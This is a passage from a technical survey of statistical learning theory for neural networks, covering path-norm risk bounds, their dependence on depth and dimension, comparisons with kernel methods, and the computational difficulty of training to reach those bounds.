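| Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro | $2^L$ | 256 | 1 million | $10^{45}$ |
| Barron and Klusowski, 2018 | $L^{3/2}$ | 11 | 36 | 663 |
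| Golowich and colleagues, Frobenius norms | $\sqrt L$ | 2.2 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Barron and Klusowski, 2019 | $\sqrt{L\log2+\log(2d)}$ | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Some depth dependence must be an artefact of the proofs. Golowich and colleagues give the example of a chain of single ReLU units, each feeding the next. If all the later weights are positive, the chain computes the same kind of function as one unit, so its complexity cannot depend on its length.

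To remove the depth factor for more general networks, they compare each layer's Frobenius norm with its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The ratio of the two is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the matrix has rank one, so that the layer passes on a single number. If the product of the ratios over all layers stays below some constant, at least one of the first r layers must have a ratio very close to 1. Replacing that layer with a rank-one matrix changes the output by order $1/\sqrt r$ and makes the rest of the network a function of one variable.

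The complexity of the remaining network is of order $\sqrt{r/n}$, up to logarithms. Balancing this against the replacement error gives $r = \sqrt n$ and a bound of order $n^{-1/4}$ that does not contain the depth. The theorem takes the smaller of this bound and $\sqrt{L/n}$. For fixed norms and ignoring logarithms, the slower $n^{-1/4}$ rate therefore applies only when $L$ exceeds $\sqrt n$, which means more than 1,000 layers with a million examples.

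Both bounds still contain the product of the Frobenius norms. If every layer has a norm of 2, the product is $2^L$, so the bounds again grow exponentially with depth. Golowich and colleagues call a bounded product "quite restrictive in practice". Their lower bound on the Rademacher complexity shows that a bound based only on the norms of the separate layers must generally contain the product of those norms. For more than one layer, however, their proof uses activation functions that, unlike ReLU, act on several units jointly.

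### The norm of a product can stay small

Barron and Klusowski give an example in which the product of the norms grows exponentially but the path norm does not. Every layer between the first and the last has the same two-by-two weight matrix

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}t&t(1-t)/s\\ s&1-t\end{pmatrix},$$

with t between 0 and 1 and s positive. For t = 1/2 and s = 1, the rows are (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 0.5). Multiplying Q by itself gives Q again, so a hundred such layers have the same matrix product as one. With output weights of 1 and 1, the total weight of all paths through these layers is 2.25 at any depth.

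The spectral and Frobenius norms of Q are both 1.25. The product of either norm over 20 layers is 87, and over 100 layers it is about 5 billion. The largest absolute sum entering a unit is 1.5, and its product over 20 layers is 3,325.

But the growth comes from a poor scaling of the units. If we halve the weights entering the second unit of each layer and double those leaving it, s becomes 1/2 and every entry of Q becomes 0.5. Both matrix norms and the largest absolute sum are then 1, so all three products stay at 1. A bound based on layer norms can thus depend on how we write the network, even when the function is simple.

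Residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, are a more practical case. Barron and Klusowski model such a layer as the identity matrix plus a matrix $Q_\ell$ of small non-negative weights. With $d$ units per layer, the identity alone has a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt d$, so with 100 units per layer the product of the Frobenius norms over ten layers is at least $10^{10}$.

The average variation also fails here, because it grows as $\sqrt d$ even if every correction is zero. In 2018, Barron and Klusowski solved this with a reduced variation that leaves out the strongest link into each unit. If the entries of all the correction matrices sum to at most S, their bound on the reduced variation depends on $e^S$ but not on d. When each layer's corrections sum to at most 1/L, S is at most 1, so $e^S$ is at most $e$, about 2.7, at any depth.

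The path norm makes this repair unnecessary. The norm is at most the sum of the absolute output weights times one factor per layer. Each factor is 1 plus the largest total correction entering any unit in that layer. If that total is at most 1/L in every layer, the product of the factors is less than e, or about 2.72. Because the condition applies to each unit separately, the corrections in a whole layer can sum to as much as d/L.

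The path norm can still grow exponentially with depth. It adds absolute values, so positive and negative weights do not cancel. A unit with 100 incoming weights of 0.1 or −0.1 has a weight vector of Euclidean length 1, but the absolute weights sum to 10. Ten layers of such units have a path norm of $10^{10}$. The additive dependence on depth in the 2019 bound is useful only if V does not grow this way.

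### A lower bound at every depth

The lower bound for one hidden layer also holds for deeper networks. A ReLU unit leaves non-negative numbers unchanged, so we can insert a layer that copies each hidden unit's output with weight 1 without changing the function or the path norm. The class of deep networks with path norm at most V therefore contains every network with one hidden layer and path norm at most V. Under the same assumptions as for one hidden layer, the minimax risk of the deep class is at least of order $V\sigma(\log d/n)^{1/2}$.

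For fixed V, B and σ, the upper and lower bounds thus depend on n and d in the same way as long as L is at most of order log d. With a million inputs, the upper bound is only a third larger for 20 layers of weights than for two. With L limited in this way, depth can reduce the worst-case risk only if the target has a smaller path norm as a deep network than as a shallow one.

Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How Many Samples Are Needed to Train a Deep Neural Network?*, proved a lower bound under a different limit on the weights. They let L be the number of hidden layers, one fewer than the number of weight layers. The absolute weights entering each unit of the first hidden layer sum to at most 1, and all the later weights together sum to at most $v_s$. The inputs are independent standard normal variables and the noise is Gaussian. For large d, they obtain

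$$R_n\ge c\,\sigma\left(\frac{v_s}{L}\right)^{L}\left(\frac{\log d}{n}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The factor $A=(v_s/L)^L$ is the largest path norm that this budget allows. The path norm is at most the product of the total weights of the later layers, and the product of $L$ numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

The packing consists of very simple functions. Choose a set S of k inputs and let

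$$f_S(x)=\frac Ak\sum_{j\in S}\max(x_j,0).$$

The first hidden layer computes the terms $\max(x_j,0)$. The next layer can add them up in a single unit, using a total weight of $v_s/L$, and each later layer multiplies the sum by $v_s/L$. The lemma on constant-weight codes gives many sets of $k$ inputs that differ from one another in at least $k/5$ inputs. The squared distance between the functions for any two of these sets is then at least of order $A^2/k$, and the logarithm of the number of sets is of order $k \log d$ if $k$ is well below $d$. Fano's inequality gives the bound when $k$ is about $A(n/\log d)^{1/2}/\sigma$.

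To show that deep networks can represent these functions, Golestaneh and colleagues carry each chosen unit separately through all the layers. This divides every layer's budget among k units and reduces the total path weight from A to $A/k^{L-1}$. In their example with three layers of later weights, two chosen units and a budget of 3, the total is 1/4 instead of 1. They treat this reduction as a constant, but k grows with n, so the construction would give a slower rate for L above 1. Merging the units in the second hidden layer avoids the reduction and preserves the stated bound.

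### What the factor does as depth grows

For a fixed budget, A rises with depth and then falls toward zero. With $v_s=10$, A is 10 for one hidden layer, 25 for two, 39 for four, 1 for ten and about one millionth for 20. If the budget grows in proportion to the depth, A grows or shrinks exponentially, depending on whether the budget per layer is above or below 1. For example, a budget of 2 per layer gives $A = 2^L$.

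When A is tiny, the weight limit forces every function in the class to be close to zero, so always predicting zero has a risk of at most order $A^2$. A small risk in this case does not show that deep networks learn efficiently. The packing also requires at least one chosen input, so n must be at least of order $\sigma^2\log d/A^2$, a condition that the theorem does not state. With $v_s=10$, 20 hidden layers, a million inputs and unit noise, this minimum is about 15 trillion examples.

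A large A requires many inputs instead, because k cannot exceed d. With 10,000 examples, unit noise and A = 1, d must be well above $100/\sqrt{\log d}$. With ten hidden layers and a budget of 2 per layer, the required d is about a thousand times larger.

The $1/\sqrt n$ rate of Golestaneh and colleagues comes from the many possible inputs, and depth affects only the scale A. Linear functions have the same slow rate if d is large and only the sum of their absolute weights is limited. The functions in the packing are sums of one-variable ramps, which a network with one hidden layer can represent. Golestaneh and colleagues infer that deep learning needs more data because least squares in linear regression has a faster rate, 1/n, but depth does not cause that difference.

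### Do the deep bounds match?

Golestaneh and colleagues consider their result to match a 2021 upper bound by Taheri and colleagues. As they quote it, that bound has the logarithm of the parameter count instead of log d, and an extra factor of log n. The first difference is minor if the widths are at most a fixed power of d, but the extra log n leaves a gap between the two bounds.

The 2019 bound of Barron and Klusowski is a closer match. It requires inputs in the cube, whereas normal variables are unbounded, but the packing argument also works for independent uniform inputs because $\max(x_j,0)$ still varies. Every network within the budget has path norm at most A, so the upper bound for the same class is of order

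$$A(\sigma+B)\left(\frac{L+\log d}{n}\right)^{1/2}.$$

For fixed A and σ, this upper bound matches the lower bound up to a constant as long as L is at most of order log d. For deeper networks, a gap of order $(L/\log d)^{1/2}$ remains. The dependence on the norm is also unsettled, as it is with one hidden layer. The functions in the packing take values up to A on the cube, so the upper bound grows as $A^2$ and the lower bound only as A. With ten hidden layers and a budget of 2 per layer, A is 1,024, and the two bounds differ by a factor of at least that order when σ = 1.

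## For which functions does the norm stay small in high dimension?

Every logarithmic bound also contains a norm of the target, and for many functions this norm grows with d. If it grows as a power of d, so does the bound. The spectral norm, which we can calculate exactly for simple functions, is an upper bound on the variation norm.

### Four worked cases

A Fourier representation writes f as a combination of waves $e^{i\omega\cdot x}$. The vector ω gives a wave's frequency along each input, and $|\tilde f(\omega)|$ is the size of its coefficient. Klusowski and Barron define the spectral norm of order s as

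$$v_{f,s}=\int\|\omega\|_1^s\,|\tilde f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

They measure frequency by the absolute sum, as they do inner weights.

ReLU networks require s = 2. Consider a single wave cos(ω·x) and let c = $\|\omega\|_1$. As z = ω·x runs from −c to c over the cube, the total change in the slope of cos z is at most 2c. A ReLU network produces these changes with units whose inner weights sum to c in absolute value, so its path norm is at most 2c², apart from a linear part.

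The function sin(θ·x) consists of two waves, at θ and −θ, with coefficients of size 1/2. If the absolute entries of θ sum to $v_0$, the second-order norm is $v_0^2$, however many inputs there are. A product of cosines over k inputs splits into $2^k$ waves:

$$\cos x_1\cdots\cos x_k = 2^{-k}\sum_{\pm} e^{i(\pm x_1\pm\cdots\pm x_k)} .$$

The absolute values of the entries in each wave's frequency vector sum to k, and the coefficients sum to 1, so the norm is k². For the product over all inputs, the norm is d².

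For the Gaussian bump $e^{-|x|^2/2}$, the coefficients are the joint density of $d$ independent standard normal variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_d$. The norm is therefore the mean of $(|Z_1|+\dots+|Z_d|)^2$, which equals $\tfrac2\pi d^2+(1-\tfrac2\pi)d$.

The table uses d = 100. The last column gives the sample size at which $V(\log d/n)^{1/2}$ reaches 0.1 if V is the second-order norm.

| Target | Second-order norm | Value for d = 100 | n for a bound of 0.1 |
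|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin(\pi x_1)$ | π² | 9.9 | 45,000 |
| Product of cosines, 3 inputs | 9 | 9 | 37,000 |
| Product of cosines, all inputs | d² | 10,000 | 46 billion |
| Gaussian bump | about 0.64d² | 6,403 | 19 billion |

For the last two targets, even the bound with exponent 1/2 is small only if n is far above $d^4\log d$. With exponent 1/3 and $v_1^4$ inside the power, n must be far above $d^8\log d$. When d > n, the bound is useful only if few inputs interact. With a million inputs and fewer than a million observations, it can reach 0.1 for products of up to five cosines, but not for six.

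A function with a large norm can still be easy to learn. If the inputs are uniform on the cube and d = 100, the full product of cosines has a mean square of about $10^{-14}$, and the Gaussian bump is nearly as small on average. Always predicting zero then gives almost no error, but the norm bound does not reflect this.

Parity is a more serious case. For k inputs that are each 0 or 1, the product of $\cos(\pi x_j)$ is 1 when an even number of the inputs equal 1, and −1 otherwise. Its mean square is 1 and its second-order norm is π²k². Parity can also be built directly from ReLU units, as a zigzag function with k − 1 kinks applied to the sum of the inputs, and this gives a similar value, a path norm of 4k² − 2k.

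### Barron's catalogue

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, introduced the first-order spectral norm and worked out its size for many kinds of function. The table lists some of them. The first four rows are for functions on the unit ball, where Barron measures frequency by Euclidean length. The bit functions are defined on the corners of a cube.

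| Function | First-order norm |
|---|---|
| Ridge function g(a·x), with a of length 1 | the norm of g, for any d |
| Gaussian bump | at most $\sqrt d$ |
| Radial function (depends only on the length of x) | typically exponential in d |
| Function with about d/2 continuous derivatives | finite, but possibly exponential in d |
| Comparison of two d-bit integers, or one bit of their sum | at most 2πd(d + 1) |
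| Decision tree with m nodes on d bits | at most πmd |

Barron also bounds the norms of functions built from other functions. If two functions have coefficients summing to $a_1$ and $a_2$, respectively, and norms $c_1$ and $c_2$, their product has a norm of at most $a_1c_2+a_2c_1$. Sums, products and polynomials of a few well-behaved functions therefore have moderate norms. Barron argues that functions in science and engineering often arise this way, so the class may suit them, but he does not measure any real targets.

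The norm also depends on the form of the inputs. A function of $\sum_j a_jx_j^2$ can have an exponentially large norm. If we add the squares of the inputs as extra inputs, the function becomes a ridge function, and its norm no longer depends on $d$.

These values do not carry over directly to the logarithmic bounds. On the cube, the first-order norm of the Gaussian bump is about 0.8d instead of $\sqrt d$. The first-order norm also controls only networks of step-like units. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) bounds the complexity of step networks by a multiple of $\sqrt{d/n}$ and gives no logarithmic version. Rescaling the inner weights and shift of a step unit does not change its output, so limiting their size has no effect.

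Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, consider functions for which the integral of $(1+|\omega|)^\alpha|\tilde f(\omega)|$ is finite. They prove that α must be at least 2 for all such functions to be limits of ReLU networks with bounded weights.

A function can also have a small variation norm and a huge spectral norm. Barron notes that for the majority function, which tells whether more than half of d bits equal 1, no power of d bounds the sum of the Fourier coefficients. Yet two ReLU units represent it exactly. If d is odd and S is the sum of the bits, the function is

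$$\max\big(S-\tfrac{d-1}2,0\big)-\max\big(S-\tfrac{d+1}2,0\big),$$

with a path norm of 2d.

### Why smoothness alone requires d/2 derivatives

Suppose we know only that f has a certain number of derivatives. This limits the squares of the Fourier coefficients, whereas the spectral norm adds up their absolute values. If the squares of N coefficients sum to 1, their absolute values can sum to as much as $\sqrt N$. The number of frequencies up to size R grows as $R^d$, so the sum of absolute values can be larger by a factor of $R^{d/2}$. To keep this sum finite, f needs d/2 additional derivatives, which make the coefficients shrink faster by the same factor. With 100 inputs, doubling the frequency range multiplies the possible sum by $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$.

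Liao and Ming (2023), in *Spectral Barron space for deep neural network approximation*, made this precise with Besov spaces, which classify functions by how quickly their high-frequency parts shrink. They proved

$$B^{\,s+d/2}_{2,1}\subset\mathcal B^s\subset B^{\,s}_{\infty,1},$$

where $\mathcal B^s$ contains the functions with finite spectral norms of orders 0 and s. The superscript of a Besov space is its smoothness. The first subscript tells how the space measures each frequency part, with 2 for mean square and ∞ for the largest value. Both inclusions are the best possible among Besov spaces. For s = 2 and 100 inputs, a smoothness of 52 in mean square guarantees a finite norm, while members of the class need a smoothness of only 2.

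Liao and Ming also show that the constants in these inclusions do not grow with d, and conclude that the result is effective in high dimension. But the Besov norm of the target may still be very large. Barron points out that the mean square of the derivatives of order s is a sum of exponentially many terms, one for each partial derivative.

Functions between the two smoothness levels qualify if their coefficients are concentrated on few frequencies. All the frequencies of a ridge function lie along one line, so the one-dimensional requirement applies, and a smoothness of 2.5 is enough for any dimension d.

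The norm condition improves the convergence rate. According to Ma and Yang, the minimax rate for functions with s derivatives is $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. Replacing s with s + d/2 changes the exponent to (d + 2s)/(2d + 2s), which is their exponent for the spectral class of order s. The spectral class therefore has the same exponent as the class of functions with d/2 more derivatives, although it contains much rougher functions.

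*Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) proves that networks with a small path norm approximate certain Lipschitz functions (functions with bounded slope) poorly, even if the networks have many layers.

### Features chosen from data and features fixed in advance

Kernel methods don't benefit from a small variation norm as networks can. Kernel ridge regression uses a fixed similarity measure $K(x,x')$, and its fit is always a weighted sum of the n functions $K(x,x_i)$. The outputs affect only the weights, because the kernel and the sampled inputs already determine the functions.

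Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, uniform on the cube, and the target is $\sqrt2\sin(\pi(x_i+x_j))$ for an unknown pair of inputs. The 499,500 possible targets are orthonormal. A fit built from n fixed functions lies in an n-dimensional space, and the squared lengths of the projections of all the targets onto this space sum to at most n. With n = 249,750 observations, the fit therefore captures on average at most half of a target's mean square, even without noise. So the risk is at least 1/2 for at least one pair, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

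An estimator that tries every sine and keeps the one that fits best almost always finds the right pair from 100 observations with unit noise. It chooses its feature after seeing the outputs, so its risk grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The norm bound explains only part of this difference. The second-order norm of each sine is about 56, so $V(\log d/n)^{1/2}$ falls to 1/2 at about 86,000 observations. The constants in the proved bound increase the required number to tens of millions.

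*On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning* gives a general reason why kernels are weak. An estimator that is linear in the outputs has the same worst-case risk on a class of functions as on all weighted averages of its members. Its worst-case risk is therefore no lower when the target is known to be a single sine than when it may be a weighted average of sines.

Bach describes the difference through two norms. Let τ be a fixed probability distribution over hidden units, and let p(u) be the outer weight of unit u relative to τ. The variation norm of a function is the smallest value of $\int|p|\,d\tau$ over all p that represent it, and the kernel norm is the smallest value of $(\int p^2\,d\tau)^{1/2}$. If a total weight of 1 is spread evenly over a fraction q of the units, $\int|p|\,d\tau$ is 1 and $(\int p^2\,d\tau)^{1/2}$ is $1/\sqrt{q}$. As the weight concentrates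 on one unit, the variation norm stays at 1 and the kernel norm generally becomes infinite.

The kernel's disadvantage also affects ridge functions, which depend on only one projection of the inputs. Two bounded derivatives are enough to give such a function a finite ReLU variation norm, but Bach shows that its kernel norm can be infinite unless it has about d/2 derivatives.

Liu and colleagues give a worst-case rate of $n^{-1/d}$ for kernel methods learning norm-bounded networks, compared with about $n^{-1/2}$ for a network fitted with a path-norm penalty. With 100 inputs, halving the error takes $2^{100}$ times as much data at the kernel rate, but only four times as much at the network rate. They also note that kernel methods need at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ samples to approximate a single ReLU unit with error $\varepsilon$.

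These exponents can make the problem look harder than it is when the norm is fixed and d is large. Barron proved that for any n fixed features, some function with first-order norm C has a squared approximation error of at least a constant times $(C/d)^2n^{-2/d}$, but the constant he guarantees is only about 0.00002. With C = 1 and d = 100, this lower bound is below $10^{-8}$, so it does not rule out an accurate kernel fit. The example with sines shows the difficulty more clearly because it counts features at a fixed norm.

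The advantage also depends on the target in experiments. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* compares networks with the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely change in training. On parities of a few bits, an ordinary two-layer network had a test error four to six orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's. On smooth targets, the kernel did as well or better.

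### Few relevant directions

A small norm is one of several proposed explanations of why some high-dimensional targets are easy. Another is that the target depends on only r directions, so that f(x) = g(Wx) for a matrix W with r rows. For a function g with bounded slope, Bach obtains an excess prediction loss of order

$$\sqrt d\; n^{-1/(r+3)}\log n ,$$

compared with $n^{-1/(d+3)}\log n$ without any structure. If each direction also involves at most q inputs and we limit the absolute sum of the inner weights, $\sqrt d$ becomes $\sqrt q\,(\log d)^{1/(r+3)}$.

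This largely agrees with the norm account, since Bach's estimator keeps the variation norm below a limit that grows with n. If g has about r/2 + 2 bounded derivatives, its variation norm is finite and the exponent is 1/2. With less smoothness the exponent falls quickly, to 1/4 for one direction and 1/8 for five.

The accounts differ when a direction mixes many inputs. The function $\cos((x_1+\dots+x_d)/\sqrt d)$ has a frequency vector of Euclidean length 1, but the absolute values of its entries sum to $\sqrt d$, and the function's second-order norm is $d$. The logarithmic bound is then small only when $n$ is far above $d^2\log d$, although the target depends on only one linear combination of the inputs.

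In *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2024) prove that the number of samples a two-layer network needs grows almost linearly with an effective dimension, which can be far smaller than d when the data have low-dimensional structure.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The inputs may also lie close to a surface with D dimensions, where D is much smaller than d. For a target with s derivatives, the rate can then improve from $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ to $n^{-2s/(2s+D)}$ without any limit on the target's norm. With a million observations, s = 2 and constants of 1, the rate is 0.59 for 100 unrestricted inputs and 0.002 for inputs near a five-dimensional surface.

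The norm can also be smaller when the data lie on a surface, because the network only has to match the target there. Suppose that all the inputs in the earlier product of 100 cosines are always equal. The target is then $\cos^{100}t$, where t is their common value. Its slope rises to about 6.1, falls to −6.1 and returns to nearly zero, a total change of about 24. A ReLU network can produce these changes with units that use the average of the inputs, so its path norm is about 24, compared with a second-order norm of 10,000 on the full cube.

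### Compositional structure

A third account assumes that the target is a composition of simple pieces. If the number of pieces is fixed, and each has s ≥ 1 derivatives and depends on at most t variables, the rate is $n^{-2s/(2s+t)}$ up to logarithms. We can write the full product of cosines as a composition by multiplying the factors in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. Each piece depends on at most two variables, so with s = 2 the exponent is 2/3, better than the 1/2 of the norm bound. But the number of pieces grows with d, and the constant in the rate may grow with it.

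The path norm can be large even for functions with this kind of structure because it multiplies weights from layer to layer. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* gives the example of a sawtooth made by applying the same two-unit network L times. The paper's norm adds across layers and is at most 6L, or 60 for ten layers. The path norm of the same ten-layer network is $6^{10}$, about 60 million. A network with one hidden layer represents this sawtooth with a path norm of about 2.1 million, so depth makes the path norm larger here. No network of any depth can represent it with a path norm below 1,024, the slope of the sawtooth. The neural tangent kernel needs on the order of $4^L$ samples to learn this target, while the minimax sample requirement for the compositional class grows only polynomially in L.

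Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024) combine the two accounts in *How DNNs break the Curse of Dimensionality*. They prove a generalisation bound for compositions of functions that each have a bounded variation norm, and conclude that deep networks can learn these compositions in ways that shallow networks cannot.

In classification with a sharp boundary, the target function jumps from 0 to 1, so its path norm is infinite, because a finite path norm limits the slope. Caragea and colleagues instead assume that the boundary between the classes is locally the graph of a function with a finite first-order spectral norm. For uniform inputs and labels without noise, networks with three hidden layers then misclassify a new input with probability at most of order $d^{3/4}\log(dn)\,n^{-1/4}$, plus a smaller term. This bound grows polynomially with d rather than exponentially. For 784 inputs and 60,000 examples,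 the sizes of MNIST, the expression is about 170 with a constant of 1, so the bound is vacuous.

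## Can a practical training method reach the logarithmic rate?

The estimator in these theorems minimises, or nearly minimises, the squared error over all networks with small enough weights. No known algorithm does this in polynomial time in general. The most common training method is gradient descent from a random start on a network with a fully connected first layer, and this method provably misses the logarithmic rate on some very simple targets.

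### Building the network one unit at a time

Fitting m hidden units at once means searching over dm inner weights. Klusowski and Barron replace this with a greedy algorithm that solves m smaller problems of d weights each. The fit starts at zero. At step m, let $R_i$ be the current residuals. The algorithm looks for a unit that correlates with them almost as well as possible:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n R_i\,\phi(\theta_m\cdot x_i)\ \ge\ \frac1c\,\sup_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n R_i\,\phi(\theta\cdot x_i).$$

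It then shrinks the old fit slightly and adds a multiple of the new unit, choosing both amounts to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the total outer weight.

A useful unit always exists. A target with variation norm v is v times a weighted average of units (with either sign), and the largest correlation in a collection is at least the average one. Let $e_m$ be the amount by which the squared error after m steps exceeds that of the best network with the same norm. Leaving out the penalty, Klusowski and Barron show that for every α between 0 and 1,

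$$e_m \le (1-\alpha)\,e_{m-1}+\alpha^2 b .$$

Choosing α = 2/(m+1) at each step gives $e_m\le 4b/m$, so the excess error falls as 1/m.

The factor c affects only the constant b. For a target with variation norm 1 and mean square 1/4, b is 2.75 if every search finds the best unit (c = 1), and the bound reaches 0.01 with 1,100 units. If every search finds a unit with only half the best correlation (c = 2), b is 6.75 and the bound reaches 0.01 with 2,700 units. Any number of units between $\sqrt n$ and n preserves the risk rates, so a search that reliably finds a unit with half the best correlation would be enough.

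### Why the search is difficult

The correlation can be almost flat in θ except near a few good answers. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each an independent random sign, and the target is the product $x_1x_2x_3$. With φ(z) = sin z, the average correlation of a unit with this target has absolute value

$$\Big|\sin\theta_1\,\sin\theta_2\,\sin\theta_3\prod_{j>3}\cos\theta_j\Big| .$$

If the absolute values of a unit's weights sum to 1, the best unit gives each of the three relevant inputs a weight of 1/3 and has a correlation of 0.035. A unit that ignores any of the three has a correlation of exactly zero, and one that spreads its weight evenly over all 1,000 inputs has a correlation of $10^{-9}$.

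When gradient descent begins from the even start, the slope in the direction of each relevant input is only about $10^{-6}$, while the random error in a slope estimated from n examples is about $1/\sqrt n$. Distinguishing the true slope from this error takes around $10^{12}$ examples. Trying all 166 million triples of inputs would work with some thousands of examples, but a product of ten inputs has $2.6\times10^{23}$ candidate sets, which is too many to try.

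Theorems about gradient training follow the same pattern. According to Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, earlier work on targets with a few relevant directions typically needed the number of examples to grow as a power of d, with an exponent that depends on the shape of the target. Their method avoids this requirement by adding noise to the gradient steps, but its running time can be exponential. They find conditions for polynomial time when the weights are confined to a curved surface such as a sphere.

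Klusowski and Barron also list several efficient algorithms with guarantees, but most assume that the target is exactly a small network, and some require a known input distribution. One of them needs a number of examples proportional to d rather than log d.

### Hardness results

*Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) cites several proofs that fitting training data exactly with a one-hidden-layer network is NP-hard. It also cites a 1998 theorem by Vu on approximate fits, which shows that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a mean squared training error below a constant times $(Kd)^{-3/2}$ for a network with K step-shaped units and d inputs.

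These results concern errors far smaller than the statistical theory requires. With 100 units and 1,000 inputs, $(Kd)^{-3/2}$ is about $3\times10^{-8}$, while the approximation error of such a network is of order 1/K, or 0.01. McDonald and Barron point out that, for noise-free data, Vu's theorem does not rule out an efficient algorithm with error of order 1/K.

Intersections of half-spaces are a more serious obstacle. McDonald (2025), in *Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, considers inputs x with entries 1 or −1 and d/2 weight vectors $w_k$ whose entries are also 1 or −1. The target f(x) is 1 if $w_k\cdot x$ is positive for every k, and 0 otherwise. Under a standard assumption about random constraint problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such targets to any desired accuracy.

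Yet each of these targets is a ReLU network with two hidden layers. Since $z_k=w_k\cdot x$ is a whole number, $\max(z_k,0)-\max(z_k-1,0)$ is 1 when $z_k$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so

$$f(x)=\max\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{d/2}\big[\max(z_k,0)-\max(z_k-1,0)\big]-\big(\tfrac d2-1\big),\,0\Big).$$

Its path norm is $d^2+d-1$. With that norm, Barron and Klusowski's 2019 bound guarantees any fixed risk with on the order of $d^4\log d$ examples. The data therefore contain enough information, but a polynomial-time method that achieved the bound for every input distribution would refute the assumption. This argument uses two hidden layers and a norm that grows with $d$, so it does not rule out an efficient method for one hidden layer and a fixed norm.

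### Sampling networks instead of minimising

For the greedy search, Klusowski and Barron suggest drawing θ at random from a distribution that favours high correlation, and gradually strengthening the preference. McDonald and Barron turned this idea into a Bayesian method. They fix the outer weights at v/m or −v/m and give each inner weight vector $w_k$ a prior distribution on the vectors with absolute sum at most 1. The posterior density is

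$$p(w)\ \propto\ p_0(w)\,\exp\Big(-\frac\beta2\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f_w(x_i)\big)^2\Big),$$

where β determines how strongly the data count against the prior. The estimate averages the predictions of networks drawn from such posteriors.

Random-walk algorithms provably draw samples quickly from a log-concave density, one whose logarithm is a concave function, because it has no separate peaks. The posterior of a network generally has many peaks. To get around this, McDonald and Barron introduce an auxiliary variable for every example and unit:

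$$\xi_{ik}=w_k\cdot x_i+\text{Gaussian noise with variance }1/\rho .$$

Fixing the ξ values adds the term $-\frac\rho2\sum_{i,k}(\xi_{ik}-w_k\cdot x_i)^2$ to the log density of the weights. This term is concave, and a large enough ρ cancels all the upward curvature from the activation function's bend, so the weights given ξ have a log-concave density.

It remains to draw ξ itself. Along any direction of length 1, the curvature of its log density is

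$$-\rho+\rho^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\text{the same combination of the }w_k\cdot x_i\,\big|\,\xi\big),$$

so this density is log-concave too if the variance is at most 1/ρ. A high dimension helps here. For a vector drawn uniformly from those with absolute sum at most 1, each weight has variance at most $1/d^2$, so $w_k\cdot x_i$ has variance at most 1/d. McDonald and Barron prove that the condition holds if

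$$m\,d\ \ge\ C(\beta n)^2 .$$

With 10,000 examples, 10 units and β = 0.1, d must be at least 100,000 times the constant C. They suspect that βn, without the square, would be enough.

*Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) gives a version for the greedy algorithm, which draws one unit at a time with probability weighted by the unit's correlation with the residuals. In one setting, where the residuals and the second derivative of φ are at most 1, the proof requires d > 20n. Both proofs therefore cover only data with more inputs than examples.

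### The prior that can be sampled and the prior with a risk bound

The risk bounds of McDonald and Barron are for a different prior, which allows only inner weights that are multiples of 1/M. Without constants, the bound on the risk is

$$\frac{m\,M\log d}{\beta n}+\frac1m+\frac1M+\beta .$$

All four terms are equal when m = M = 1/β = $(n/\log d)^{1/4}$, which gives a risk of order $(\log d/n)^{1/4}$. If the noise is Gaussian and β matches its variance, the last term disappears from a related bound on the Kullback divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of outputs is from the true one. The exponent in that bound is then 1/3. In his thesis, McDonald also obtains an exponent of 1/3 for the squared error of the greedy version.

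The grid prior has a risk guarantee but no proof of fast sampling, while the continuous uniform prior has a proof of fast sampling but no risk guarantee. The most recent text of the paper says that no statistical guarantee is known for the prior and the values of β that allow fast sampling. The abstract of the journal version, *Rapid Bayesian computation and estimation for neural networks via log-concave coupling* (McDonald and Barron, 2026), mentions only the sampling result.

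A short calculation suggests that the gap is more than a technicality. The standard proof needs the prior to give reasonable probability to good networks, and its bound includes a penalty equal to the logarithm of one over that probability, divided by βn. Suppose the target depends on one of 1,000 inputs. The uniform prior gives this input an absolute weight of at least 1/2 with probability $2^{-1000}$, so the penalty before division is 693. The grid prior with M = 10 puts all the weight on this input with probability at least $2001^{-10}$, so the penalty before division is at most 76. With d inputs, these figures become about 0.69d for the uniform prior and at most M log(2d + 1) for the grid prior. When d > n and β is at most 1, the uniform prior therefore adds more than 0.69 to the bound for a single unit.

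McDonald tried to connect the priors by randomly rounding a continuous weight vector to a grid vector, using the same sampling of inputs that shortens the list of candidate networks. The best bound he could prove on the extra risk of the continuous prior does not shrink with n. A conjectured inequality would give an exponent of 1/6 up to logarithmic factors, but the known conditions for it don't hold here. Going from a grid vector back to a continuous one shows why the connection is weak. If the grid vector puts all its weight on one input, the corresponding continuous vector gives that input an average weight of only (M+1)/(M+d+1), about 0.01 for d = 1,000 and M = 10.

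### Gradient descent treats all directions alike

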